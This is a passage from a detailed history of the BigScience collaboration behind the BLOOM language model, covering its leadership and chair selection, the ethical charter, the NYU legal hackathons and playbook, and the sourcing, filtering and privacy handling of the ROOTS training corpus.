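The rule made sense for a project that relied on volunteers and had a fixed period on a supercomputer, because there would still be something to train the model on if the volunteers left. But the result might have been very different from what the organisers wanted. Akiki and colleagues criticise developers for using web text mainly because it is convenient, and a dataset that a few overworked chairs had taken from Common Crawl could have faced the same criticism.

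The list of chairs is better evidence of who was responsible for a task than of who carried it out. *BLOOM* lists 35 "major contributors", who either spent more than a fifth of their time on BigScience or were indispensable to the model. Nineteen of them appear in the table above. The other sixteen include Teven Le Scao, who was deliberately listed as first author, and Stas Bekman, an ordinary member of the engineering group. Two of the engineering chairs, Ryabinin and Zhang, are not among the 35.

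### How people became chairs

Most chairs nominated themselves by adding their names to a group's entry as a suggested edit, which notified the organisers. A group could have three or four chairs without difficulty, and the existing chairs had a say in whether to accept another. If nobody volunteered, the organisation group approached people with suitable skills. It also voted to settle disagreements over chairs.

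The organisers, and Wolf in particular, could still reject a candidate or ask a chair to step down. The reason given in BigScience's guide was a mismatch between the demands of the role and the person's involvement, so the rule was aimed at chairs who did too little, not at those who disagreed with Wolf. But it included no right of appeal. The guide put the project's practical success above individual wishes and warned of "a certain degree of arbitrariness". Akiki and colleagues do not mention Wolf removing or rejecting anyone.

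The organisation group therefore had considerable influence over who led the other groups. Besides Fan, Gallé and Ilić, it had thirteen members, seven of whom are also listed as chairs of other groups: Wolf, Sanh, Jernite, Strobelt, Rieser, Gehrmann and Pavlick. If all sixteen voted on a new chair, existing chairs would have had a majority of ten to six. This overlap presumably made coordination easier, since the same people heard about problems in data, modelling and evaluation, but it also meant that existing chairs helped choose new ones.

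Meetup's biography of Ilić describes her as a technical program manager at Hugging Face, a job that involves planning and coordinating a project. At least one of the organisation group's three chairs was therefore on the company's staff by then. Ilić also led MLT, a machine-learning non-profit, at the time.

The people who organised BigScience changed as the project went on. Under "Organization", *BLOOM* credits eleven people, with Wolf deliberately last. The category combines people who coordinated the project with people who wrote the retrospective, so it doesn't always show why someone is listed. Four of the eleven (Fan, Douwe Kiela, Mathilde Bras and Younes Belkada) did not write the retrospective, so they must be listed for coordinating. Of these four, only Fan is on the 2021 list of the organisation group's members, so the other three probably joined later.

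### How far the project was bottom-up

Akiki and colleagues describe BigScience as "very bottom-up" from the beginning. According to a 2022 talk abstract from Teratec, a French high-performance computing association, the thirty groups made the decisions at every step.

There is good evidence that this was true of the research itself. Participants could start groups that the founders had not planned and pursue questions that had little to do with BLOOM. The biomedical and historical-text groups eventually became projects of their own. Some participants even thought they had too much freedom. When Akiki and colleagues asked them what a future project should do differently, one of the most common requests was for more steering, and people who had joined late said it was hard to find their way among so many groups and channels. Only 24 people answered, so the survey is weak evidence of what the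 1,200 who registered thought, but it doesn't suggest that the organisers directed everything from above.

The description fits the leadership less well. Before the first group met, the founders had already decided to build a very large language model. A group could argue about the model's design, but it had no obvious way to stop the project or replace its main goal. Hugging Face staff also held several of the most important posts. Jernite oversaw the data groups, Sanh shared responsibility for modelling with Bach, and Wolf was one of four chairs of the group that prepared the policy for sharing the model.

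The retrospective's claim comes from people who knew the project well but experienced it from the position in which a bottom-up structure gives people the most freedom. Six of its seven authors were chairs, and the seventh, Christopher Akiki, belonged to the organisation group. In its guide to the working groups, BigScience calls the selection of chairs "quite bottom-up" but immediately adds that there is a validation step. The guide's description seems more accurate, because almost anyone could volunteer to lead a group but a small core could reject them.

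### The effort to diversify the leadership

The organisers were aware that self-selected leaders tend to be people who already know the organisers or can easily spare the time. Akiki and colleagues write that the organisers gave as much weight to diversity among the leaders as among participants in general. They wanted to avoid what critics call "helicopter research", in which a few institutions direct work on other people's languages or communities and keep control of the results.

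They therefore began looking for people outside their own networks while the project's goals could still change. They approached grassroots organisations, advocacy groups concerned with the internet and equity, national libraries, and universities with at least one staff member working on language processing. They chose among these by location and by expertise in subjects such as sociolinguistics and the regulation of technology. They explained the project to each person they contacted and said where they thought that person's knowledge would fit. Most people agreed to a video call, and some who could not take part suggested colleagues.

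The organisation group contacted individual participants and asked what would make it easier for them to serve as chairs. Chairing took more time than ordinary membership, and the project could not pay for it, so a researcher whose employer counted BigScience as part of the job could accept more easily than someone who would have to do the work outside working hours. Akiki and colleagues do not report what the participants answered or whether the organisers changed anything as a result.

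They also give no figures on the chairs' countries, professions or gender, though they have some for the contributors. They traced 365 people who had worked directly on something the project released, and mapped 308 of them to 38 countries of residence. The largest group lived in the United States, but others lived in Kenya, Nigeria, Vietnam and Brazil. These numbers suggest that the outreach may have helped broaden participation, although we can't separate its effect from that of the publicity around an open project.

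The range of professions was narrower. Most of the 24 people who answered the survey had a background in computer science, often combined with another subject such as linguistics or law, and most said they had worked with other computer scientists. These results don't show whether the chairs were more or less diverse than the people they led. The working-group list doesn't show this either, because it gives only names, which don't reliably indicate where people live or what they were trained to do.

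## 2021 to 2022: the ethical charter and the legal research

The founders had named openness, inclusion and responsibility as their values when they applied for computing time. The Legal and Ethical Scholarship group was mainly responsible for turning these values into something the other working groups could use. Its four chairs were Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Giada Pistilli, Somaieh Nikpoor and David Lansky. Pistilli was an ethicist at Hugging Face and a doctoral candidate in philosophy at Sorbonne University. Muñoz Ferrandis was the company's counsel for technology and regulation, and was writing a doctorate on open source and technical standards. Nikpoor also co-authored the paper on ROOTS, the text collection on which BigScience trained BLOOM.

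The group collected legal questions from across the project and coordinated two larger pieces of work, an ethical charter and a week of research by law students.

The charter has no named authors. BigScience describes a bottom-up effort to gather all participants' opinions, followed by a final revision by unnamed experts in applied ethics and law. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) says that the Legal and Ethical Scholarship group coordinated the work with the organisation group, and credits the result to everyone who chose to take part. Pistilli was probably the main drafter, or at least one of the main drafters. She was the philosopher among the chairs whose professions are known, and in June 2022, posting as giadap, she offered to answer questions on the charter's page about its method and "collective drafting" (giadap, 2022, *Hello ethics world!*).

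### The text of the charter

In the charter's preamble, BigScience explained that language research was advancing quickly and that its risks were growing along with its possible benefits. The charter was meant to set out values that contributors could commit to, guide the drafting of documents on particular ethical and legal issues, and promote those values among other researchers. It applied to all the project's activities.

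Members signed the code of conduct when they joined, but they did not sign the charter in the same way. The charter's preamble states that members hold its values and are accountable for them, individually and as a group, but does not name anyone they would have to answer to. A member who disagreed with a value had the right to object "at appropriate times and places".

BigScience also acknowledged in the preamble that some research would not benefit society and that it could not predict every use of its work. On this point it referred readers to the licence and the model card, and it promised to revise the charter when necessary.

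The rest of the text defines nine values. Five are intrinsic, meaning that BigScience considered them worth pursuing for their own sake. The other four are extrinsic and serve as means to the first five. BigScience pairs them as follows:

| Intrinsic value | Definition | Extrinsic value that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | A welcoming process and equal access to the results, without discrimination, so that people feel they belong | Interdisciplinarity: links between computer science, law, linguistics, philosophy and other subjects |
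| Diversity | A community drawn from many countries, disciplines and kinds of institution | Multilingualism: covering the 20 most spoken languages first, and possibly hundreds later |
| Reproducibility | Making sure that experiments and conclusions can be reproduced | Transparency: sharing progress and building tools to explain and monitor the results |
| Openness | Researchers anywhere can join, and the project releases its results openly, with regard to the risks | Accessibility: explaining the work to the public, especially communities that shared data |
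| Responsibility | Contributors answer for the social and environmental effects of their work, alone and together | None |

Some of these definitions require much more of members than others. The entry on diversity mostly describes the existing community, with more than 900 researchers and communities from 50 countries, so it is hard to see how a member could have violated it. The entry on inclusivity rules out discrimination on grounds such as religion, gender, age and political orientation. Responsibility has no extrinsic value to serve it, but it comes with some of the most concrete tasks, including creating tools to measure and reduce energy use and a legal guide for researchers.

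In its definition of openness, BigScience promised to release the model openly while "taking into account the risks", a qualification that could justify anything from an unconditional download to a licence with a long list of forbidden uses.

### Value pluralism and harmony

The drafters started from value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values and none is the standard for judging the others. Akiki and colleagues write that people may rank the values differently, but no value counts as less important. An engineer could care most about reproducibility and a lawyer about responsibility, and neither would be a worse member of the project for it.

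Jernite and his co-authors say they found the main Western ethical theories ill-suited to such a mixed group. In their view, virtue ethics (which starts from good character), utilitarianism (which judges actions by their consequences) and deontology (which starts from duties) all aim at a single definition of values. They turned instead to the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different things exist side by side and adjust to each other without becoming the same. The charter quotes the philosopher Chenyang Li, who describes harmony as a relation between several parties that always depends on the context.

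Suppose one participant wants everybody to be able to download BLOOM without conditions, and another fears that someone will use it to spread false information. If the charter ranked openness above responsibility, the first would prevail. Under the principle of harmony, both have a legitimate claim, and the group has to look for an arrangement that respects both, such as an open model with some forbidden uses. But the principle doesn't specify how many uses to forbid, so people with very different answers could each claim to be following it.

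The contrast with Western philosophy also seems exaggerated. To distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic values, the drafters cited a chapter by Chris Heathwood in an Oxford handbook, and the chapter's title refers to pluralism about value. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) later based its account of values on the American pragmatist John Dewey and connected the drafting with the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which people settle norms by discussing them. The drafters could have defended their pluralism with these sources alone. Harmony may have appealed to them partly because it showed that an international project did not have to take its ethics only from Europe and North America.

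### Intrinsic and extrinsic values

Akiki and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of value with inclusivity and interdisciplinarity. Inclusivity was meant to last for the whole project. Interdisciplinarity was a way of achieving it, and BigScience could replace it with something else. For instance, if joint meetings of lawyers and programmers left both groups feeling out of place, the organisers could try mentoring newcomers instead, without reconsidering their commitment to inclusivity.

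*Stronger Together* gives the example of a company that could state openly that its AI system collects all of its users' personal data. The system would be transparent, but this would not make it good. Transparency counts in a system's favour only if it serves some further value, such as accountability.

It is less clear that BigScience sorted its own values correctly. It listed reproducibility as an intrinsic value, but scientists mostly want reproducible results because they make errors easier to find, which suggests that reproducibility is also a means. Akiki and colleagues write that the intrinsic values were supposed to be "unshakable", while Pistilli and colleagues write that the charter allowed people to question them. The drafters probably expected most revisions to concern the extrinsic values, but the text doesn't limit revisions to these.

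### Drafting and adoption

Participants began by collecting ideas about their shared values in a common document. For several months they met live every two weeks and, between meetings, wrote comments on Slack and in the draft. Akiki and colleagues considered the live meetings particularly important because discussing what people cared about brought out strong feelings.

Getting busy researchers to take part was difficult. Engagement increased after the first draft gave people something definite to discuss. This probably made the charter more widely read, but those who arrived late were reacting to a list that others had chosen.

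BigScience adopted the final version of the charter by questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues do not report how many people answered, exactly what it asked or how much support the charter needed. Turnout may not have been high, since only 24 people answered the end-of-project survey.

A questionnaire takes a few minutes and can reach people who have no time for meetings on ethics or whose time zones make them hard to attend. Akiki and colleagues accept that it left less room for discussing individual points. For example, two people who approve of "responsibility" may give the same answer even if one is thinking of carbon emissions and the other of hate speech. A questionnaire also fits badly with decision-making by consensus, because somebody still has to reply to any objection it records. Akiki and colleagues do not describe what happened to objections.

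Jernite and his co-authors write that, under the consensus rule, the chairs discussed disputes involving several working groups, for example over the project's timeline, by video call and in writing. In a few cases the participants eventually asked another core organiser, whom the co-authors don't name, to decide. A small group therefore sometimes made the final decision, though only when the participants asked.

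The charter is undated. It mentions the January 2022 legal hackathon and a "future" language model, and BLOOM's licence, dated 19 May 2022, cites it. BigScience therefore seems to have finished it around early 2022, about a year after the grant application. Akiki and colleagues write that the charter shaped all the processes behind BLOOM and its training data. Earlier drafts and the values in the grant application may have done so, but the finished charter came too late to guide the first year's decisions.

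### The legal hackathon

The organisers wanted the legal research to let participants in many countries work on the project without breaking the law, and to show how different legal systems put values like those in the charter into practice.

In the first week of January 2022, more than 30 New York University law students researched questions that the working groups had raised over the previous months. Akiki and colleagues call them legal scholars, while BigScience's *Legal Hackathon with NYU Law and AI2* describes them as students on the university's master of laws programme, most of them already qualified lawyers in their home countries. The university ran the week with AI2, the Allen Institute for AI, as part of a scheme of unpaid research for public-interest organisations.

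Jernite and colleagues group the questions under five themes:

- Intellectual property: which texts the law protects, and whether that protection carries over to a dataset or a model made from them.
- Licensing: which licences suit AI systems, and how these relate to terms of use and regulation.
- Research exceptions: whether researchers may use protected material more freely than others, and whether other countries have anything like fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying.
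- Privacy: what the law requires of researchers who handle different kinds of web content.
- Regulated content: whether the law forbids collecting, storing or training on certain material.

A group that wanted to collect posts from a Brazilian web forum, for example, might have to check whether the posts were under copyright, whether the forum's terms prohibited copying, whether a research exception applied, and whether the posts contained personal details or illegal content. The answers could be different for a forum in Japan.

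### The legal playbook

The students drafted hundreds of pages, which became the *Legal Playbook for Natural Language Processing Researchers*. Hugging Face's *AI Legal Hackathons* dates the playbook to March 2022. Each part covers one jurisdiction, with an overview of its legal system followed by common questions about intellectual property, licensing, privacy, the automated analysis of large collections of text, and restricted content or technologies.

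The entry for the *Legal Playbook for Natural Language Processing Researchers (BigScience)* in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI lists ten jurisdictions: Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, Colombia, France, Japan, South Africa, South Korea and Switzerland. Jernite and colleagues mention nine, so the students may have added one later, or the two sources may count differently. The United States is not on the OECD's list, although more of BLOOM's traceable contributors lived there than in any other country. Kenya, Nigeria and India are also missing, so participants there had to look elsewhere for advice on their own law.

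The playbook was meant for people without a legal department: researchers at public institutions, particularly those with little money, and communities whose languages the technology serves poorly. Its stated aims refer to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on the right to share in scientific progress. Anyone may copy and adapt it for free with attribution. It is not legal advice, and it describes the law only as of its last update. AI law has changed a great deal since 2022, so a researcher today could use the playbook as a list of questions but would have to check whether the answers still hold.

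There is little evidence of how many people used it. The OECD entry has no use cases, but users have to submit these themselves, so their absence is only weak evidence of low use.

The hackathons continued after BigScience ended. In 2023, students examined whether developers could use contract or copyright law to enforce restrictions on a model's use, including across borders. In 2024, they worked on generative AI's harms, privacy, and the differences between European and American regulation. NYU Law's *Data & Society and BigScience Legal Hackathon* (2025) shows that the BigScience name was still in use in March 2025, by which time the research institute Data & Society had joined.

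### What force the charter had

BLOOM's licence is the best evidence that the charter influenced a decision. In the preamble, BigScience states that the charter and the model card informed the terms, and that it does not want to impose its values on users but is determined to protect its community from inappropriate uses of the work.

The connection to the charter is looser in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute series, where participants explain the model's release by citing inclusivity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. They wanted communities everywhere to be able to examine how BLOOM handled their languages, while reducing the risk of misuse. Another article in the series presents the rules on training data as a way to meet several of the same goals. These articles show that participants used the charter's vocabulary. They are weaker evidence that the charter changed anyone's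 mind, because the participants had helped develop these values and would probably have argued in similar terms without it.

BigScience is not known to have reversed a decision or reprimanded anyone because of the charter. Doing so would have been difficult because the project had no ethics committee to hear complaints and no legal entity to hold anyone to account. BigScience's *Disclaimer* does mention a plan to create a legal entity for data governance and community purposes.

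BigScience adapted its code of conduct from the Contributor Covenant, a standard text for open-source projects, and included guidelines modelled on an "enforcement ladder", which matches the response to the seriousness of the offence. The code therefore set consequences for insulting another member on Slack, whereas the charter did not provide for any response if a group fell short of it by making its experiments impossible to reproduce.

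In the final survey, some participants criticised the dominance of English, which was awkward for a project that listed multilingualism among its values. Akiki and colleagues reply that this would be hard to change. That is probably true of a collaboration across 38 countries, but their reply also shows how easily the project could acknowledge a problem with one of its values without acting on it.

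### Combining charters, licences and documentation

In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli and colleagues accept that a charter is hard to enforce on its own and argue that it should work together with a licence and technical documentation. The charter covers how people *ought* to use a technology, the licence how they *shall* use it, and the documentation how they *can* use it.

The ethical charter makes contributors responsible for the effects of their work on society. BLOOM's model card warns that the model's output may look factual but be wrong, and places biomedical uses outside its intended scope. The licence makes this concern a condition of use by forbidding users from using the model to give medical advice.

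The paper also calls for using the documentation to test whether the values are realistic, with reproducibility as an example. The charter promises it, the licence lets people study and reuse the model, and the model card lists the equipment needed. Most universities would not have enough GPUs to repeat BLOOM's full training run, even with permission and complete instructions. They could study the finished model or repeat smaller experiments, which is a more modest kind of reproducibility than the charter suggests.

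The paper's main limitation is that a licence binds the people who use a model, while BigScience wrote the charter for the people who made it. A licence could give the project a claim against a company that used BLOOM for a forbidden purpose, but it would not help a member who thought BigScience itself had neglected inclusivity or its environmental responsibility. The paper also leaves aside whether such licences can be enforced, because the law varies so much between countries, and calls for research on how well the whole approach works in practice. Its authors all worked for Hugging Face, which funded the paper, and at least three of them had chaired BigScience groups, so an outside assessment would be useful.

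Critics of AI ethics have a more basic objection, that charters are too vague and remote from practice to achieve anything. Pistilli and colleagues cite L. Munn's 2022 article *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* and agree that many charters fail because they try to apply everywhere. They also warn against "ethics shopping", in which organisations choose whichever principles suit them. They argue, however, that a charter can be useful if it belongs to a particular project, and that writing one is itself a moral exercise because collaborators have to explain and negotiate what they value.

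This is a reasonable defence of the meetings and the written discussion. It is less convincing for members who only filled in a questionnaire, since they missed most of the exercise that was supposed to make the charter worthwhile. The authors also argue that a project should discuss its values before it develops anything. BigScience managed this only in part, but a later team at Hugging Face tried to do it from the start. In *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle*, researchers working on models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images, published their charter and asked for criticism while they could still change their plans.

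## 2021 to early 2022: who governed and assembled the training data

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face oversaw the groups that produced ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus. He also led the governance group with Huu Nguyen and Meg Mitchell, so he helped write the rules for the corpus he was overseeing. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) credits him with defining the main goals, advising on collection and filtering, and contributing some early software. His Hugging Face colleagues ran several later stages: Albert Villanova del Moral led the gathering of sources, Violette Lepercq managed the final cleaning, and Teven Le Scao led the last quality checks.

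### How the data groups depended on one another

The governance group worked out who could hold and use text, and on what terms. The sourcing group found and described the text, and the tooling group wrote software to process it. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, use the example of personal information to show why none of these groups could finish its work alone. The governance group had to decide what counts as personal information, which varies between legal systems, and whether to hide it or restrict access to it. The tooling group needed that definition before it could write programs to find the information. The sourcing group could make this easier by avoiding sources that contained a lot of it. A separate privacy group studied the risks and worked on removing personal information from the text.

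The governance group grew from about ten people to more than fifty. Its three leaders wrote most of the first planning documents. One of them then read the documents in chronological order and marked every value the writers had stated or assumed. The group agreed on definitions of these values during live calls. The list included privacy, consent, local knowledge and a fair share of the benefits for people whose language data others use. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia had warned that completely open data could lead to exploitation.

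At least some of this work probably came before the ethical charter, although Laurençon and colleagues describe the charter as the starting point. The governance group aimed to have its values ready within two months, long before BigScience finished the charter.

### Why the work ran in parallel

Because the dates on Jean Zay were fixed, the data groups had to start work that depended on decisions other groups had not yet made. Akiki and colleagues point out that the recent growth in scale had made earlier work hard to reuse, so the groups had few established procedures to follow.

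The preamble to the draft contract for data suppliers describes the catalogue of sources as already built, so volunteers had found the sources before the governance group had a standard agreement to offer the owners. Ideally, BigScience would have written the contract before approaching the owners of suitable text. The privacy group also ran out of time and had to replace its most ambitious tool with a much simpler one.

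### The governance design

Jernite and colleagues wanted people to keep some control over their text after it entered a dataset. They thought existing arrangements were inadequate. A central archive usually decides by itself how others may use its data, while a public repository, such as Hugging Face's, relies on whoever uploads a dataset to check that sharing it is legal.

Their alternative was an international network with six roles. Suppose a Kenyan radio station has transcripts of its Swahili phone-in programmes, and a laboratory in Paris wants to train a model on them:

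| Role | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-holder | Has property or privacy rights in the text | The station and its callers |
| Provider | Brings the text into the network | The station |
| Host | Stores the text and controls access | A university in Nairobi |
| Modeller | Uses the text for research or training | The Paris laboratory |
| Helper | Advises on the law and on the interests of those affected | A Kenyan lawyer or an advocacy group |
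| Data Stewardship Organization | Brings the others together and supplies standard contracts and tools | An international body |

*BLOOM* also uses the word "custodian" for holders of data, which would cover both the station and the university.

The first agreement, between the station and the university, would set out who could use the transcripts and for what, and could entitle the station to a cleaned copy. The second, between the university and the laboratory, would pass on the station's conditions and forbid the laboratory to distribute copies. The Data Stewardship Organization would sign neither, but would offer a template to stations that could not afford a lawyer.

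If a caller later found her phone number in a transcript, she could ask the university to delete it. The university might also require the laboratory to download a fresh version after a fixed period, so the number would eventually disappear from the laboratory's copy too. The ban on distributing copies matters because the university cannot delete a number from files it doesn't know about. The design favours a host near the provider because the caller and the university would then share a legal system and probably similar ideas of what is private.

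This control makes experiments harder to repeat, because another laboratory cannot use exactly the same data if the text keeps changing. Jernite and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need to repeat experiments, but make people's right to have their data removed central to the design.

They also published a draft contract (version 0.1) between providers and hosts. A provider could choose how widely the host might share the text, from not at all to publicly under a standard licence. Either side could end the agreement with 60 days' notice, after which both would have to stop using the data and delete it. Work already completed with the data would be unaffected, so in the radio example, the station could withdraw its transcripts from the university but could not make the laboratory retrain a finished model without them.

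The draft calls the provider's licence "irrevocable" and "perpetual", yet lets the provider terminate it. It also refers to a clause on governing law that it doesn't contain, a serious omission in a contract meant for parties in different countries. Disputes would first go through a procedure overseen by the BigScience community, which had no legal entity to administer one.

### What BigScience put into practice

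BigScience did not manage to fully establish the international organisation before training began. It had only a design, a draft contract and some rules for handling ROOTS. *BLOOM* describes three practical results: the organisers asked some providers for explicit permission, kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing, and decided source by source what they could release.

Keeping the sources separate was probably the most useful of these measures. If the organisers had mixed them at the start, they would have struggled to remove a newspaper's articles after a complaint, or to release a public-domain book without also releasing a private forum post.

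BigScience's informal structure limited what it could offer providers. It had no money for licensing fees, according to Akiki and colleagues, and the draft contract required providers to license their text for free. A publisher that depended on selling its archive had little reason to accept. These terms were hard to reconcile with fair reward, which BigScience had listed among its values.

### Who chose the languages

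The participants chose most of the languages. BigScience began with eight of the most widely spoken languages in the world and looked for fluent speakers to work on them. It then expanded the list on the advice of language communities, from Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which covers much of sub-Saharan Africa, and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Finally, any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they promised to select its sources and guide the processing.

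The promise mattered because automatic language identification often fails for languages with little text online. A program may label a page as Wolof when it is in another language or consists of meaningless characters, and nobody will notice the mistake unless someone on the project reads Wolof.

The rule also made the list depend on who had joined and had time to spare. ROOTS includes Basque and Catalan but not German, Russian or Japanese, although the ethical charter named the 20 most spoken languages as the first goal and these three usually appear on such lists. German came second only to English among the languages in the organisers' small final survey, so German speakers were evidently present, but either too few volunteered for this task or they preferred to work on something else.

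### The sourcing hackathons

To find text in these languages, the sourcing group built an online catalogue to which anyone could submit an entry. It then held hackathons with Masakhane (a collective of African language researchers), Machine Learning Tokyo and LatinX in AI. At these events, volunteers worked together to enter information about each source, but not its text. They could also list sources that BigScience was unlikely to use, because the organisers wanted the catalogue to help with the volunteers' own research.

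The hackathons produced 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. All Niger-Congo languages counted as one category, so the minimum did not guarantee much text in any particular African language.

Other participants compiled a list of Arabic resources and proposed 456 websites to broaden the geographical range of several large languages. BigScience extracted the sites' pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, rather than visiting the sites directly. These sites and others from the catalogue made up 614 addresses, of which 539 yielded usable text. After cleaning, Spanish had 108 of the remaining sites and no other language had more than 22, which suggests that a few energetic participants could shape the corpus considerably.

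### One source: the S2ORC papers

One source in the training set was S2ORC, a large collection of English-language scientific papers. It isn't clear who first proposed it. BigScience sought explicit permission from AI2, the research institute that manages the collection. Kyle Lo, the lead author of the paper introducing S2ORC, worked at AI2 and took part in BigScience's data work. According to the author notes, he added one dataset to ROOTS, very likely S2ORC.

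At another hackathon, participants gathered the sources in a restricted area of Hugging Face's website. They converted every document to the same format, with one field for the text and another for information for tracing it to its source. S2ORC overlapped with a collection of preprints and another of biomedical articles. The final list includes S2ORC but neither of the others, so the organisers seem to have kept it as the main source of English-language papers.

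They then chose cleaning steps for each source. For academic text, one program deleted lines with too few common words, such as "the" and "of", because such lines usually belong to a bibliography. The organisers applied their final privacy filter only to general web text, not to S2ORC, so an author's email address could have remained in a paper. After cleaning, S2ORC became part of the English portion of ROOTS.

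BigScience also sought permission to use articles from the newspaper *Le Monde*, but the list of sources published by Laurençon and colleagues does not include it. It is unclear whether the newspaper refused or its articles entered the corpus in some other way.

Cleaning could easily go wrong. One program deleted repeated lines because they are often menus or advertisements, but it also deleted whole articles that the archive had saved at several addresses. Participants noticed this with a tool that showed the text before and after each step. When they removed duplicate pages before deleting repeated lines, the dataset grew from 7 to 134 megabytes.

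### Text from the general web

The selected sources made up 62 per cent of ROOTS. The other 38 per cent came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages drawn from Common Crawl. The organisers said they used OSCAR because earlier models had relied heavily on web text, so leaving it out would have made comparisons difficult, and because they were about a third short of the text they needed to make the best use of their computing time.

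The division makes ROOTS look less dependent on web crawling than it was. The 62 per cent includes WuDaoCorpora, a web-based collection that supplied much of the Chinese text, and websites extracted from Common Crawl. Someone had deliberately selected these sources, unlike the text in the other 38 per cent.

To filter OSCAR, BigScience defined good text as text "written by humans for humans", without judging its grammar or subject. One filter looked for repetition. It counted every sequence of a chosen number of characters in a document and calculated

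repetition ratio = sum of the k largest counts ÷ sum of all counts

where k is the square root of the number of different sequences, rounded down. In the phrase "ok ok good ok", there are 11 three-character sequences if spaces count, and nine of them are different. This makes k equal to 3. The three largest counts are 2, 2 and 1, so the ratio is 5/11, or about 0.45. The program discarded documents above a limit that native speakers had set for their language. Using only the most frequent sequence would have made short texts look too repetitive, while adding up every sequence that occurred more than once would have penalised long ones.

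Another filter targeted pornographic spam. Earlier block lists had also removed text by gay and transgender people and text in African American English. BigScience therefore told native speakers to list only words that were always pornographic and to leave out insults and words about race or sexual orientation. Together, the filters removed about 5 per cent of the documents in Basque, 17 per cent in English and 49 per cent in Bengali.

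### The privacy work

Nguyen and at least eleven other participants developed a tool called muliwai to find personal information in more than 100 languages. If it found a possible name in a Swahili sentence, it could translate the sentence into English and check whether the name still looked like one. It then translated the result back to locate the name in the original. It also searched for ages, addresses and official identification numbers.

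BigScience did not use muliwai on ROOTS because the corpus was very large, nobody had been able to fully assess how its changes would affect a language model, and the computing schedule left no time to find out. Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni instead led work on a simpler method, which searched for fixed patterns of characters. It removed email addresses, social media usernames, IP addresses, and long numbers such as phone and credit card numbers.

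A pattern can match an email address by its form but can't match most names, so a page saying that a named woman in a small town had a particular illness could pass through unchanged. The organisers accepted some mistaken deletions, but only in OSCAR, which they considered the greatest privacy risk. Laurençon and colleagues concede that the removal was "far from exhaustive" and that asking every person in a web crawl for consent was practically impossible.

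### The finished corpus

ROOTS contained 498 datasets and 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. The 46 natural languages include simplified and traditional Chinese as separate entries. The table shows the four largest natural languages, the two largest African ones and the three smallest languages overall.

| Language | Size in bytes | Share of ROOTS |
|---|---|---|
| English | 484,953,009,124 | 30% |
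| Simplified Chinese | 261,019,433,892 | 16% |
| French | 208,242,620,434 | 13% |
| Spanish | 175,098,365,045 | 11% |
| Swahili | 236,482,543 | 0.015% |
| Yoruba | 89,695,835 | 0.006% |
| Bambara | 391,747 | 0.00002% |
| Kikuyu | 359,615 | 0.00002% |
| Tumbuka | 170,360 | 0.00001% |

Programming languages took up another 11 per cent. Measuring text in bytes somewhat overstates the share of languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Hindi and Arabic, because their letters take more bytes than unaccented Latin letters. This doesn't explain the gap between English and Tumbuka, which both use Latin letters.

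Of the 46 natural languages in ROOTS, 22 are African languages of the Niger-Congo and Mande families. Together they make up about 0.43 gigabytes, or less than 0.03 per cent of the corpus, and three quarters of that is Swahili and Yoruba. Tumbuka, spoken mainly in Malawi and Zambia, has about a hundred book pages of text, and its only listed source is Wikipedia.

One reason is that BigScience used OSCAR only for the 13 languages in which native speakers had set the filters, and none of the 22 was among them. The organisers defend this approach by arguing that multilingual collections made without such expertise often turn out very different from what their makers intended. That is a good argument for leaving out unchecked text, but a weaker one for presenting BLOOM as a model of 46 languages, since the model can hardly have learned much Tumbuka from so little text. Text in related languages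 may have helped, but there was very little of it for most of those languages too.

Laurençon and colleagues also admit that relying on medium-sized and large digital sources favours people and language varieties already well represented in writing. The three-speaker rule could bring in people who knew a language well, but they could not catalogue text that nobody had digitised.

### Copyright and access to ROOTS

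BigScience had explicit agreements for only some of its sources. Laurençon and colleagues say the legal status of text collected from the web is extremely unclear in many countries. American fair use generally protects academic researchers but may not cover research in a company. The organisers therefore consulted their legal group and released the text selectively. This reduced the risk of distributing protected work but did not give authors a choice about whether BLOOM learned from their writing.

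A software bug limited the code collected from GitHub to files under the GPL, a family of licences that generally requires people who distribute modified code to share it on the same terms. The organisers disclosed the mistake, but the model had already been trained on a narrower selection of code than they had planned.

As of June 2024, when the journal version of *BLOOM* appeared, the organisers were offering direct access to 223 of the 498 datasets. They withheld the others because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the original custodians. The first release required users to commit to the ethical charter. Researchers who needed the whole corpus could apply to join the organisers' analysis of it, and anyone could explore its composition with online tools.

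BigScience complained that outsiders could not inspect GPT-3's training data. ROOTS was much better documented, and outsiders could see where most of its text came from. But to check whether BLOOM had copied a sentence from one of the other 275 datasets, they still needed the organisers' help or had to find the original source.

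## 2021 to July 2022: who designed the model and ran the training

The Architecture and Scaling group, chaired by Julien Launay of the company LightOn and Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, made most of the decisions about BLOOM's design. About a hundred people signed up as members, but far fewer did the main experiments. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang et al., 2022) reports those experiments and lists 19 authors, eight of them at Hugging Face. Five authors share the main credit: Teven Le Scao, Thomas Wang, Lucile Saulnier and Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, and Daniel Hesslow of LightOn. Launay and Beltagy supervised the work.

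The group could not train several full-sized models and keep the best, so it trained small ones and assumed that what worked for them would also work at a hundred times the size. *BLOOM* acknowledges that this assumption is open to doubt, because later research found that models start to behave differently above about 6.7 billion parameters, and most of the group's test models had 1.3 billion.

### Decoder or encoder-decoder

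Nearly all large language models are Transformers, networks that process each token by weighing its connections to other tokens, which is called attention. In a decoder-only Transformer, such as GPT-3, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. An encoder-decoder has one part that processes the whole input, where each token can draw on the tokens before and after it, and a second part that then generates the output.

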